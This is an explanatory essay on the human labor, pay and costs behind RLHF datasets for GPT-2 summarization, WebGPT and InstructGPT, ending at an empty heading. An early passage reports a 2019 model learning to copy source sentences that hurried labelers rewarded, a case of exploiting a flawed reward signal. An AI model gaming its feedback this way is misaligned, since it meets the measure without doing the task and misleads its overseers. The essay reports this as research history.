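Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 on people's choices among its outputs. The labelers came from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The researchers' software sent Scale a text with four possible outputs, and a labeler picked the best one. To explain the task, the researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

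This worked for simple requests. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach the model to continue a story in a cheerful tone, and using 20,000 did not improve the results. Even 60,000 choices did not teach it to summarize properly. It learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Scale's labelers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time.

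Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate and easy to check, so labelers who mainly looked for copying could work quickly. The labelers also often disagreed with the researchers. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with Scale's labelers only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

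The team collected labels continuously while the model trained, which made these problems hard to catch. Its software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers and retrained the reward model 19 times as answers arrived. A poor worker's choices might have influenced the reward model before anyone identified the worker. The researchers planned to collect future labels in large batches, which would leave time to check them.

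The labelers had some reason to prefer the opening sentences of news articles. In the 2020 summarization project, better-trained labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where this preference was especially strong and found that the human summary left out a key point in 13 and included information that was not in the article in 10. For Reddit posts, Scale's labelers had preferred the opening sentences to the human summary 97% of the time, but the 2020 labelers rated such extracts poorly. Closer supervision probably explains part of this reversal. The 2020 team had also discarded very short human summaries, which tended to be worse, and this may explain another part.

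### Teaching labelers to agree with researchers

For the 2020 project, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. The researchers gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and wrote that labelers would learn this "through practice and feedback".

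The team recruited people through Upwork, a freelancing website, and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. Recruits first went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, the team's website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Recruits stayed on if they met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

In the main work, labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed afterward. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could see who tended to disagree with the others and show them those cases. Labelers could ask for help in a chat room, at office hours and occasionally on video calls.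 The researchers dismissed the lowest performers.

Some comparisons remained difficult. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary mentioned both the dresses and her bridal party, but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and causing offense. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

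Overall, the training worked. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another and 27 points above the 50% expected from guessing. In 2019, Scale's labelers had been 21 points above guessing on Reddit summaries, compared with 35 for the researchers. The 2020 model was also much better, but this is weaker evidence of better labels because the team also used larger language models and a modified training algorithm.

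When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually paid for only one judgment per comparison so that they could collect more comparisons. Their tests supported this choice, since leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and including low-confidence judgments worked better than omitting them. These labelers had all passed the training, however, so the labels from 2019 would not necessarily have worked as well.

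### Thousands of hours and several rounds

The researchers said the 2020 training set required "thousands of labeler hours" and significant time of their own for quality control. They did not publish an exact total. If labelers spent between 2,000 and 10,000 hours on the 64,832 comparisons, each one took roughly two to nine minutes on average.

The paper's acknowledgments name 36 contractors, a small workforce for the amount of data. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree.

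Cost also limited what the project could show. A fair test of comparisons against demonstrations would have given labelers the same number of hours to write good summaries, then trained a second model on those. Stiennon and colleagues did not run this test, which they called "prohibitively expensive." Their supervised model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, so the project showed that human comparisons could improve on ordinary Reddit summaries, but not whether comparisons were the best use of a labeler's time.

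Even with a larger budget, the team would have had to collect the dataset in stages, because later batches included summaries from models improved with earlier reward models. The first reward model used about 10,800 comparisons, the second about 41,900, the third about 47,100 and the last nearly 65,000. According to the counts in the paper's appendix, about 24,000 comparisons, or 37% of the total, involved at least one summary from an improved model. The researchers thought a simpler procedure could probably have replicated their results, so fewer rounds might have been enough, but this kind of data still takes some calendar time to collect.

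### Answers researched on the web

Producing a demonstration can take much longer than comparing short summaries. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. For each demonstration, a contractor used a simplified browser to search, open pages and save quotations, then wrote an answer with references. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

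Comparisons were also slow. A contractor read two answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well the sources supported each claim. The contractor then rated the answers on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, contractors had to follow this full procedure only 10% of the time. The team trained the reward model only on the overall verdicts, so the other steps mainly helped contractors judge more carefully. Contractors did not have to check facts independently, because the researchers expected that to be difficult and subjective.

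The paper reports the number of items and the average time for each, which together give an estimate of the labor.

| Work | Items | Average time | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 6,209 | 15 minutes | 1,550 |
| Comparisons | 21,548 | 10 minutes | 3,590 |
| Total | 27,757 | | 5,140 |

That is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The total excludes the contractors' trial periods and all the researchers' time. It includes about 5,500 comparisons, which took some 900 hours, that the team used only to evaluate its models.

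Ten contractors from Upwork supplied around a quarter of the data, and 46 from Surge AI, a labeling company, supplied the rest. The five most productive of these 56 people produced about half of the data. If their share of the hours was similar, each worked about 510 hours, or roughly 13 weeks full time, while the other 51 averaged about 50 hours. A project like this therefore depended more on finding a few people who were good at the task and willing to keep doing it than on having a large workforce.

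Nakano and colleagues selected contractors through a paid trial lasting a few hours and checked each candidate's work by hand. Most of those they hired had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeler. Labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. These rates were close to those from the summarization project, although the material was much harder.

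The comparisons took about 70% of the hours and improved the answers. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to pick one. People preferred its choice to a single answer from the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, and to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time. A model that only imitated the contractors would not be expected to write answers that people prefer to theirs.

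### The InstructGPT labelers

OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's labelers through two of the channels it had used for its summarization project. Lecture slides from Princeton University put the number at 40 people, from Upwork and Scale AI. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), a summary of a talk by Long Ouyang, who helped build the model, describes a mix of freelancers hired directly by OpenAI and specialized labelers recruited by Scale. Ouyang and several other members of the InstructGPT team had also worked on the summarization project, so they already had a tested way of training labelers and could avoid repeating the mistakes of 2019.

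The new project covered a far wider range of requests, including some that could cause harm or offense. OpenAI therefore tested applicants and selected those who were good at recognizing and responding to sensitive prompts. Researchers guided the labelers with written instructions, feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. Because the prompts came from customers, people also had to remove personal information from them before adding them to the training set.

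According to the online course Brain Drip, about 40 contractors wrote about 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT, an average of 325 each. At 15 minutes per demonstration, the time WebGPT's took, the work would have taken 3,250 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work per contractor. The real figure was probably lower, since InstructGPT's contractors did not have to document a web search for every answer. Ranking outputs took additional time, and OpenAI used more prompts for the comparisons than for the demonstrations.

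With so few labelers, the model could have learned the tastes of one small group. To check, OpenAI showed the model's outputs to new labelers who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. OpenAI also trained reward models on judgments from some labelers and found that they predicted other labelers' judgments well. However, the new labelers also came from Scale and Upwork, so comparing them with the original group could reveal individual labelers' quirks but not preferences shared by the people these firms tend to recruit.

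InstructGPT could do some basic coding, although none of its labelers were programmers. Andresen reports that Ouyang suspected this came from the variety of uses customers had found for the models. OpenAI later took on roughly 1,000 remote contractors in six months, according to Albergotti and Matsakis's January 2023 report for Semafor, *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*. About 40% were programmers hired to produce data for OpenAI's models. The other 60% did data labeling, which the report defines as including images and audio, so it is unclear how many wrote or ranked text. The hiring overlapped with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the programmers alone outnumbered InstructGPT's labelers by about ten to one.

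Google relied partly on existing text to make its models better at conversation. According to the Princeton University slides, it added 1.12 billion dialogues to the data for the first stage of training LaMDA, a conversational model it published in 2022. Those dialogues contained 13.39 billion utterances, far more than any company could pay people to write. Such text can teach a model what conversation looks like, but it lacks labels showing which replies are helpful, which OpenAI paid its labelers to provide.

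### Pay and working conditions

The summarization and WebGPT teams both paid labelers by the hour, regardless of how many tasks they finished. This gave labelers less reason to rush, although the summarization team expected a minimum speed. Neither paper states the hourly rate.

Nakano and colleagues surveyed their contractors three times. In the vast majority of responses, contractors said that they enjoyed the work and that the pay was fair, though in a significant minority they called the work repetitive. The survey went only to people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so it left out those who had quit early and were probably less satisfied.

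Press reports give some pay rates, mostly from after ChatGPT's release. NBC News interviewed two OpenAI contractors in 2023, according to TechSpot. The News, a Pakistani newspaper covering the same investigation, reported that their pay started at $15 an hour, without benefits. One of them, Savreux, had labeled photos as well as helping to improve ChatGPT's responses, so the rate does not apply only to writing and ranking text.

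Pay elsewhere in the industry varied by a factor of ten. In an interview published by NPR Illinois (2023), the journalist Josh Dzieza described people who earned $30 an hour or more for rating chatbot responses. This work was increasingly moving to the United States because it required fluent English and sometimes specialist knowledge. Another chatbot worker Dzieza had met made about $3 an hour and did not know who the client was.

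Expert answers later became much more expensive. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour to answer advanced questions, including one about methods for studying genetic variants. Each answer took about two hours, so it cost around $200 in pay alone. OpenAI used the answers to help its models with similar questions from customers.

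Checking the work has also become harder. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI now has thousands of contractors and that several were fired for using AI to do the work. InstructGPT's first labelers would have struggled to do this because no widely available model wrote answers good enough to pass as theirs.

### Labels for toxic text from Kenya

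*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, is the best-known account of the labor behind ChatGPT. It describes workers who labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They did not write demonstrations or rank a model's answers. OpenAI used their labels to train a tool that detects such material, which it later built into ChatGPT. The workers began in November 2021, ten months after OpenAI had put the first InstructGPT model on its API, so their work could not have affected when that model appeared.

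About three dozen people did this work for Sama, a San Francisco-based outsourcing company. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Perrigo, who reviewed payslips and interviewed four employees. Sama said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. Three employees said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70.

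All four employees said the work had left them with mental scars. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage about sexual abuse. The employees described counseling sessions as rare and unhelpful, but Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. Sama canceled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It cited a separate OpenAI project that had included requests for illegal images, but employees said their managers had blamed an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and some lost their jobs.

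OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for this work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. The Kenyan workers earned far less than the contractors in the NBC report, but an hour of their labor cost OpenAI nearly as much as those contractors' $15 starting wage. Scale, Lionbridge and Surge AI were also intermediaries, so the wages of the people they supplied may greatly understate what OpenAI paid for the summarization and WebGPT data.

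## Where the prompts came from

People who wrote templates and task definitions mostly took their inputs from existing datasets, but OpenAI wanted prompts like the requests its customers would make. It got them from customers trying an early InstructGPT model and from the labelers who wrote the demonstrations. Labelers supplied most of the prompts used for demonstrations, although OpenAI's announcement gives the impression that most came from customers.

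### Prompts typed into the Playground

Customers could use OpenAI's models by sending text from their own software through the API or by typing into the Playground, a web page for trying the models out. The only customer prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT were those typed into the Playground and sent to an earlier InstructGPT model, which it had deployed in January 2021.

Playground users were unrepresentative of the general public. New customers had to join a waitlist until November 2021. When OpenAI removed the waitlist, it said it had tens of thousands of developers on its platform and described the Playground as a way to prototype with its models (OpenAI, 2021). Many of the prompts therefore probably came from developers guessing what their own users would ask. Someone like Dana's colleague, who wanted the main point of an email, would most likely have reached the model through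 a developer's app, and OpenAI left those requests out.

Before using the prompts, OpenAI removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text, as happens when a developer keeps an instruction and changes only the material below it. It also used no more than 200 prompts from any one user, according to Wang and Chen's 2022 Princeton lecture, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. With that limit, the 31,144 customer prompts in the reinforcement learning stage must have come from at least 156 accounts. OpenAI then split the prompts into training and test data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both.

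### The starting problem in January 2021

Customers could not type prompts to the January 2021 model until it was in use, so OpenAI needed another source of prompts to train its first instruction-following model.

OpenAI already had prompts that customers had sent to the original GPT-3 since June 2020, but few of them were instructions. Customers instead typed patterns for GPT-3 to continue, such as a few worked examples or the opening lines of the text they wanted. Because GPT-3 followed instructions badly, they had little reason to write the instructions OpenAI needed to improve it.

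OpenAI therefore asked its labelers to write three kinds of prompts. For the first, labelers made up any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks were varied. The second kind gave an instruction followed by several example queries and responses. For the third, labelers wrote prompts based on the uses people had described in their applications to the API waitlist. If an applicant planned a customer service tool, for instance, a labeler might have written a prompt asking for a one-line summary of a complaint.

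OpenAI had an advantage in its waitlist applications, in which people explained what they hoped to do with a language model. A university group would not have had these. However, the applications described uses and did not supply finished prompts, and another group could have learned something similar by interviewing office workers or programmers.

Long Ouyang told Andresen that a colleague suggested the project when OpenAI was about to launch the API, but in Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, he placed the idea immediately after the launch. Ryan Lowe said in the same interview that Paul Christiano, who then managed the alignment team, wrote the original proposal. Counting from either date, the team took roughly seven months to turn the idea into a deployed model. Labelers can start writing prompts as soon as somebody hires and instructs them, so a shortage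 of real user prompts cannot explain why the first model took that long.

### Who wrote the prompts for each stage

The table shows who wrote the training prompts for the InstructGPT models that OpenAI described in 2022.

| Stage | Labelers' prompts | Customers' prompts | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

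OpenAI kept another 1,653 demonstrations to check the model during development. These bring the total to 14,378, the same number that *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists for the InstructGPT demonstrations.

Only about one demonstration in nine answered a customer's prompt, contrary to the usual description of the dataset. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote of "human-written demonstrations on prompts submitted to our API", and *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) likewise describes labelers answering customers' prompts. Customers did supply most of the prompts for the later stages, in which labelers ranked the model's answers and the reward model scored new ones.

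The order of the work probably explains the difference. Lowe told Arize that demonstrations can change a model's behavior drastically, while rankings are better for fine adjustments. If a model writes only bad summaries, he said, showing it good ones helps more than ranking the bad ones. OpenAI would therefore have needed many demonstrations at the beginning, when labelers were its main source of instructions. By the time it needed more comparisons, customers had been typing instructions to the January 2021 model.

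In the last stage, the reward model did the scoring, so OpenAI could also add thousands of customers' prompts without paying anyone to respond to them.

Until the week of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the InstructGPT models on the API were trained without this last stage. If the shares in the table also held for those models, customers' prompts entered their training mostly with outputs that labelers had rated, and only occasionally with answers that labelers had written.

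Real user prompts also had a disadvantage, because labelers saw only the text and had to guess what the customer wanted. For the prompt "whats the upshot of this", a labeler might have preferred a full summary when the customer only wanted to know whether to reply.

### What customers asked for

OpenAI sorted customers' prompts by use. A newsletter article, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: When the Math Ain't Enough*, reproduces the shares.

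| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating new text, such as a story or an advertisement | 45.6% |
| Open questions, answered from general knowledge | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Closed questions, answered from a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Text generation and brainstorming made up 57% of the prompts. Classification, closed questions and extraction, which are easy to score and therefore common in academic datasets, made up only 8%. A researcher who matched the mix of tasks in those datasets would have trained a model mostly on tasks these customers seldom wanted.

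The newsletter article's further claim that OpenAI built its demonstrations to follow this mix is doubtful, because labelers wrote 89% of the prompts for them and OpenAI had asked for variety in the ones that labelers invented freely. The prompts based on waitlist applications may have brought the demonstrations closer to customers' habits, but the demonstrations did not necessarily match the table.

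The prompts also varied in form. A customer who wanted a story about a frog could ask for one, paste in two frog stories and leave space for a third, or type the first few lines and let the model continue. The last two are ways to prompt a base model, and some customers kept using them after they had a model that followed instructions. More than 96% of the dataset was in English.

### What other groups could use

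A group without OpenAI's customers could still find millions of questions that people had asked for their own reasons. *FineInstructions* (2026), which turns user-written queries into templates, drew 10.6 million from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 7.47 million from Reddit. It took another 3.01 million from GooAQ, a 2021 collection of questions that people type into Google. Some of the forum posts may date from after 2022, but Stack Exchange and Reddit were already large in 2020.

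OpenAI took most of WebGPT's questions from Reddit. Daniel Khashabi, who worked on Natural Instructions, also led the work on GooAQ, a large collection of real questions. Academic researchers therefore knew how to collect such questions in bulk while they were building instruction datasets from other material.

Forum questions cover only some of what people want from a language model, because people write them for other people. Forum users ask for facts, advice and opinions, but they seldom ask strangers to shorten a paragraph or suggest twenty names for a bakery, and they have good reason not to post a colleague's email. Social media conversations have a similar limitation. LCCC, which Tsinghua University released in August 2020, contains 12 million such conversations in Chinese, but they are between people and include few instructions to carry out a task.

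Companies with a search engine or a voice assistant had private records of users' requests. These would have been a useful source of questions, but people adapt their requests to what they expect a product to do, as GPT-3's first customers did. Few people would have asked a search engine in 2020 to write a cover letter. A company could get such prompts from users only by giving them a model that could respond, so it would have faced the same starting problem as OpenAI.

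OpenAI again lacked enough suitable prompts when it built ChatGPT. It had two years of customers' prompts, but only 8.4% had been chat, so it had people write both sides of conversations, including the user's.

Several other organizations had people write prompts in 2023. The software company Databricks released 15,011 examples written by thousands of its employees, slightly more than OpenAI's total for InstructGPT demonstrations. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, gathered 161,443 messages with the help of more than 13,500 people. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counts 55,507 of these as messages from the user's side, and 22,079 after keeping only English prompts and removing duplicates and texts of unsuitable length.

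Neither project needed a product with customers. An organization with enough employees or volunteers could have done the same in 2020, but it would have had less idea what to ask them for. Databricks gave its employees categories from OpenAI's published list, and both projects released their data after ChatGPT had shown what people would do with such a model.

### Public collections of real conversations

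Outside researchers got large numbers of real user prompts only after ChatGPT's release. The first big source was ShareGPT, a website where people could share their ChatGPT conversations. *Datasets for Large Language Models* dates a collection of 90,000 of these conversations to April 2023, more than two years after OpenAI deployed the model whose users supplied its Playground prompts. That September, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August. WildChat followed in 2024, and by early 2026 researchers were using a much larger version, WildChat-4.8M.

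ShareGPT users asked for different things than OpenAI's early customers did. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) found that 19.9% of ShareGPT requests were for help with coding and 21.3% for help with writing. OpenAI's list of uses has no category for code, which made up a tiny part of the InstructGPT data. One likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT was much better at programming than the model in the Playground in early 2021. People also chose which conversations to share, and may have favored impressive or amusing ones.

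LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat avoid that kind of selection but have their own bias. *How2Everything* (2026) sorted both collections into the categories from OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT and found consistent differences from ChatGPT's traffic. For example, requests to generate an argument or a summary made up 3.6% of ChatGPT conversations but 7.5% and 5.5% of those in the two public collections. The paper's explanation is that the public conversations came from open web services with few restrictions, whose users differ from those of a finished product. By this time, people outside OpenAI had far more conversations than OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, but they still lacked a representative sample of what ChatGPT's users wanted.

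Most user-written prompts still come from older kinds of sources. *FineInstructions* drew about 1.2 million queries from WildChat and two LMSYS collections, and about 21 million from Stack Exchange, Reddit and GooAQ.

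## What each kind of dataset cost in hours, money and months

OpenAI paid labelers for their answers and rankings, while students and volunteers wrote task definitions for course credit, co-authorship or nothing. To compare the two, everybody's time needs a price. The same formula works for all three kinds of data:

cost = n × (m / 60) × w + s,

where n is the number of items, m the minutes each one takes, w the hourly rate, and s the cost of supervision, tools and rejected work. An item can be a template, a task definition, a demonstration or a set of ranked answers. WebGPT's contractors, for example, wrote 6,209 demonstrations at about 15 minutes each. At $15 an hour, that comes to 6,209 × 15/60 × $15, or about $23,300, before adding s.

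### Prices for unpaid and earlier work

For labelers, the table below uses a low rate of $15 an hour, the reported starting pay of some ChatGPT contractors in 2023, and a high rate of $50. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives $50 as the top of the range for data annotation and about $1 as the bottom.

Researchers and volunteers need a different rate. The low value is $30 an hour, an assumption meant to suit a graduate student. The high value is $165 an hour. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the median cost of employing a researcher or engineer at an AI company at $330,000 a year, including equity, taxes and benefits, which is divided here by 2,000 working hours.

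The time per template is also an assumption, because *PromptSource* does not report one. The table allows 10 to 60 minutes.

The last column adds inherited labor, meaning work people had already done for another purpose. It prices each example from an academic dataset at 14 to 40 cents, from the cost of a SQuAD question to that of a sentence written for an entailment dataset. ZEST's 36 cents per finished answer falls within that range. For questions and prompts that Reddit users or OpenAI's customers typed, the table assumes one minute each at a labeler's rate.

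R marks a reported figure, C a calculated one and A an assumption. The table leaves out s, except for any part OpenAI included in its total for InstructGPT.

| Dataset | Items | Time per item | Hours | Hourly rate | New labor only | With inherited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN templates | 620 (R) | 10–60 minutes (A) | 100–620 (C) | $30–$165 (A) | $3,100–$102,000 (C) | $264,000–$846,000 (C) |
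| Natural Instructions | 61 (R) | 5–34 hours (R) | 305–2,070 (C) | $30–$165 (A) | $9,200–$342,000 (C) | $36,000–$419,000 (C) |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, new tasks | 1,555 (C) | 2–6 hours (A) | 3,100–9,300 (C) | $30–$165 (A) | $93,000–$1.5 million (C) | $790,000–$3.5 million (C) |
| WebGPT | 27,757 (C) | 10–15 minutes (R) | 5,140 (C) | $15–$50 (A) | $77,000–$257,000 (C) | $84,000–$280,000 (C) |
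| InstructGPT | 47,600 (C) | 25 minutes (C) | 20,000 (R) | $15–$50 (A) | $300,000–$1 million (C) | $315,000–$1.05 million (C) |

The ranges are wide, in large part because of the choice of wage. FLAN's high estimate is 33 times its low one, because the time per template varies by a factor of 6 and the wage by a factor of 5.5. The high figure for Super-NaturalInstructions is especially unrealistic, because it is calculated as if students and volunteers were paid like employees of a leading AI company.

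Even so, FLAN's templates clearly took little work. At an hour per template, four people could have written all 620 in about four weeks. The 36 BigScience contributors wrote 2,073 templates. At the same assumed speeds, that would have taken 350 to 2,070 hours in total, or less than 60 hours per person.

Counting the labor inherited from earlier datasets changes the ranking by hours. FLAN used at most 30,000 examples from each of 62 datasets, or up to 1.86 million in total. Writing that many at the speeds behind the 14-cent and 40-cent prices would take about 29,000 to 50,000 hours, more than OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. This estimate could be too high because some of the datasets had far fewer than 30,000 examples, or too low because summaries and translations probably took longer to write than the short items used to set the prices.

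The inherited total for Super-NaturalInstructions is large mostly because the dataset has five million instances. Wang and colleagues saw little gain beyond 64 instances per task. Keeping only that many would leave about 103,000 instances and reduce the replacement cost from between $700,000 and $2 million to between $14,000 and $41,000.

OpenAI's customers typed at most about 59,000 of InstructGPT's training prompts. At a minute each, that is less than 1,000 hours of work, worth $15,000 to $49,000. Paying people to type that many prompts would have cost very little, so any advantage InstructGPT got from customers came from what they asked for.

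### What 20,000 hours cost

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) states that InstructGPT took "about 20,000 hours of human feedback". OpenAI did not break the figure down or say what it paid.

The training data contained 14,378 demonstrations, including those kept back for checking, and labelers ranked answers to 33,207 prompts. At 5 to 15 minutes per demonstration and 5 to 20 per ranking, this work would have taken between 4,000 and 14,700 hours, which is less than the published total. The published total may also include time that labelers spent in training, on answers OpenAI discarded, or on judging finished models. If so, the estimates for the other datasets may also be too low, because they count only the items that ended up in the data.

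The next table shows how InstructGPT's labor cost depends on the hours and the rate. The $100 column allows for a large markup by an intermediary such as Sama, which charged OpenAI several times what its workers took home.

| Hours | At $15 an hour | At $50 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (low count of items) | $60,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 14,700 (high count of items) | $221,000 | $735,000 | $1.5 million |
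| 20,000 (OpenAI's total) | $300,000 | $1 million | $2 million |

These figures are for the InstructGPT models that OpenAI described in 2022. The model it deployed in January 2021 probably cost less, because most of the customer prompts and the rankings of answers to them came later.

### The price of GPT-3

OpenAI had already paid for a much more expensive input, the base model. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a 2020 article for the cloud company Lambda, Li estimated that one training run would cost $4.6 million. Li divided the number of calculations by the theoretical speed of one graphics chip, which gave 355 years of work, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 an hour. Chips seldom reach their theoretical speed, but Li also left out special circuits that could have made them faster.

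Cottier and colleagues reached $4 million by counting only the value that the hardware lost while OpenAI was using it, but they included experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run. The two estimates are therefore less alike than they look. For the models in their study, the cost of renting chips averaged about twice the cost by their preferred method.

Tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions took far less computing than training it. Ericsson's 2023 summary of the InstructGPT paper lists 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 and 60 for InstructGPT, or 1.6% as much, which matches OpenAI's figure of less than 2%. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day. The supervised step took about 4 petaflop/s-days.

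At Li's prices, 1.6% of the training run is about $76,000. Labelers' pay of $300,000 to $1 million would be 4 to 13 times as much. Counting experiments and failed runs would narrow the gap. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run, and at the top of that range InstructGPT's computing would have cost about $300,000. OpenAI's comparison with pretraining is accurate, but it omits labelers' pay, which was probably a larger expense than the computing.

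Researchers' time may have cost as much as the labelers. OpenAI's announcement names 20 people who worked on the paper or the post. Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time each contributor to a model had spent on it, and used a median of 20% of full-time work. At that share, nine months of work by 20 people at $330,000 a year each would cost about $1 million. Their range of 5% to 80% would give $250,000 to $4 million. They warn that their pay figures may be unreliable for OpenAI's early years, when the value of its equity was hard to judge.

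Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, guessed that developing it cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He gave this estimate, which he called "pretty rough", in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post he wrote after ChatGPT's release. The estimate covered the code for RLHF, hiring and managing labelers, computing, and researchers' effort.

Converting Leike's guess into dollars requires a figure for GPT-3's development cost that includes staff. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware made up 47–64% of the total development cost of four large models, including GPT-3. If GPT-3 was in that range, its hardware cost of $4 million implies a total of about $6.3 million to $8.5 million. By Leike's guess, InstructGPT would then have cost roughly $300,000 to $1.7 million. Adding up labelers, computing and a middle value for researchers gives $1.4 million to $2.3 million, so the two estimates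 overlap only between $1.4 million and $1.7 million. They most likely differ because of the researchers' share, which depends on a guess about how 20 people divided their time.

Leike also thought that most of the cost did not depend on model size. Labelers take as long to write a good answer for a small model as for a large one. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million over its development. A $2 million project would cost half as much as GPT-3's hardware but only about 2% as much as GPT-4's. Leike noted, however, that developers have reason to spend more on tuning a model that cost more to build.

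For a group without a base model, hardware was a much greater obstacle than labelers. Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware for a training run costs 10 to 100 times as much to buy as it loses in value during the run. Labeling has no comparable upfront cost, since a group can hire a few people for a week and see whether their answers help. OpenAI already had both the hardware and the base model in 2020. It had recently spent several million dollars on GPT-3 and could probably have found another million or two for a project it considered important.

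### Nine months, later three

According to Leike, the whole process took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time he wrote the post, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" within three months. The nine months may refer to the version OpenAI described in 2022, because OpenAI had not yet published GPT-3 nine months before January 2021.

Leike listed seven steps: collecting prompts, collecting demonstrations, supervised training, collecting comparisons, training reward models, reinforcement learning, and human evaluation. Most of them depend on the result of an earlier step. For example, labelers cannot rank a model's answers until a model produces answers worth ranking. Each step also usually takes several attempts. If the supervised model ignores half of a two-part request, the team has to find out whether the problem is in the code, the demonstrations or the instructions to labelers,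 and then repeat the step.

Hiring more labelers shortens only some of these steps. As a simple model, let

weeks = L / (p × h) + E,

where L is the total hours of labeling, p the number of labelers, h the hours each works per week, and E the weeks spent on everything else. With 20,000 hours shared among 40 people, each labeler worked 500 hours. If they worked 40 hours a week, labeling took 12.5 weeks of the nine months, which is about 39 weeks. The other 26.5 weeks went to engineering, testing and waiting. Doubling the number of labelers would have reduced 39 weeks to about 33.

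The answer changes if the labelers worked part time, as many freelancers do. At 20 hours a week, labeling would have taken 25 weeks, and doubling the workforce would have cut the total to 26.5 weeks. Both calculations assume that labeling and engineering never overlapped. If they did, extra labelers would have saved less time, since engineers would have been working while the labels came in.

Leike attributed the later improvement, from nine months to three, to reusing data and code. Under the model, if the labelers worked full-time, reusing every old label would have saved at most 12.5 of the 26 weeks saved overall, so better code and experience must have provided at least half of the improvement. If they worked part-time, reused data could explain nearly all of it. OpenAI has not published the labelers' weekly hours, so how much each contributed remains uncertain.

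Volunteers can be faster because fewer steps in their work depend on earlier ones. The 88 contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions added most of its tasks in about four months. They could work on different tasks at once, and nobody had to wait for a newly trained model before writing the next task. By the estimates in the first table, their labor could have cost anywhere from a third as much as InstructGPT's to more than InstructGPT's high estimate, but the work took less than half as long.

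A slow process can be expensive even when its labor is cheap. Leike pointed out that each day of delay has a commercial cost if customers would already pay for the untuned model. A company in a hurry might therefore release a base model first and a tuned version later, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

### Whether data became the larger expense

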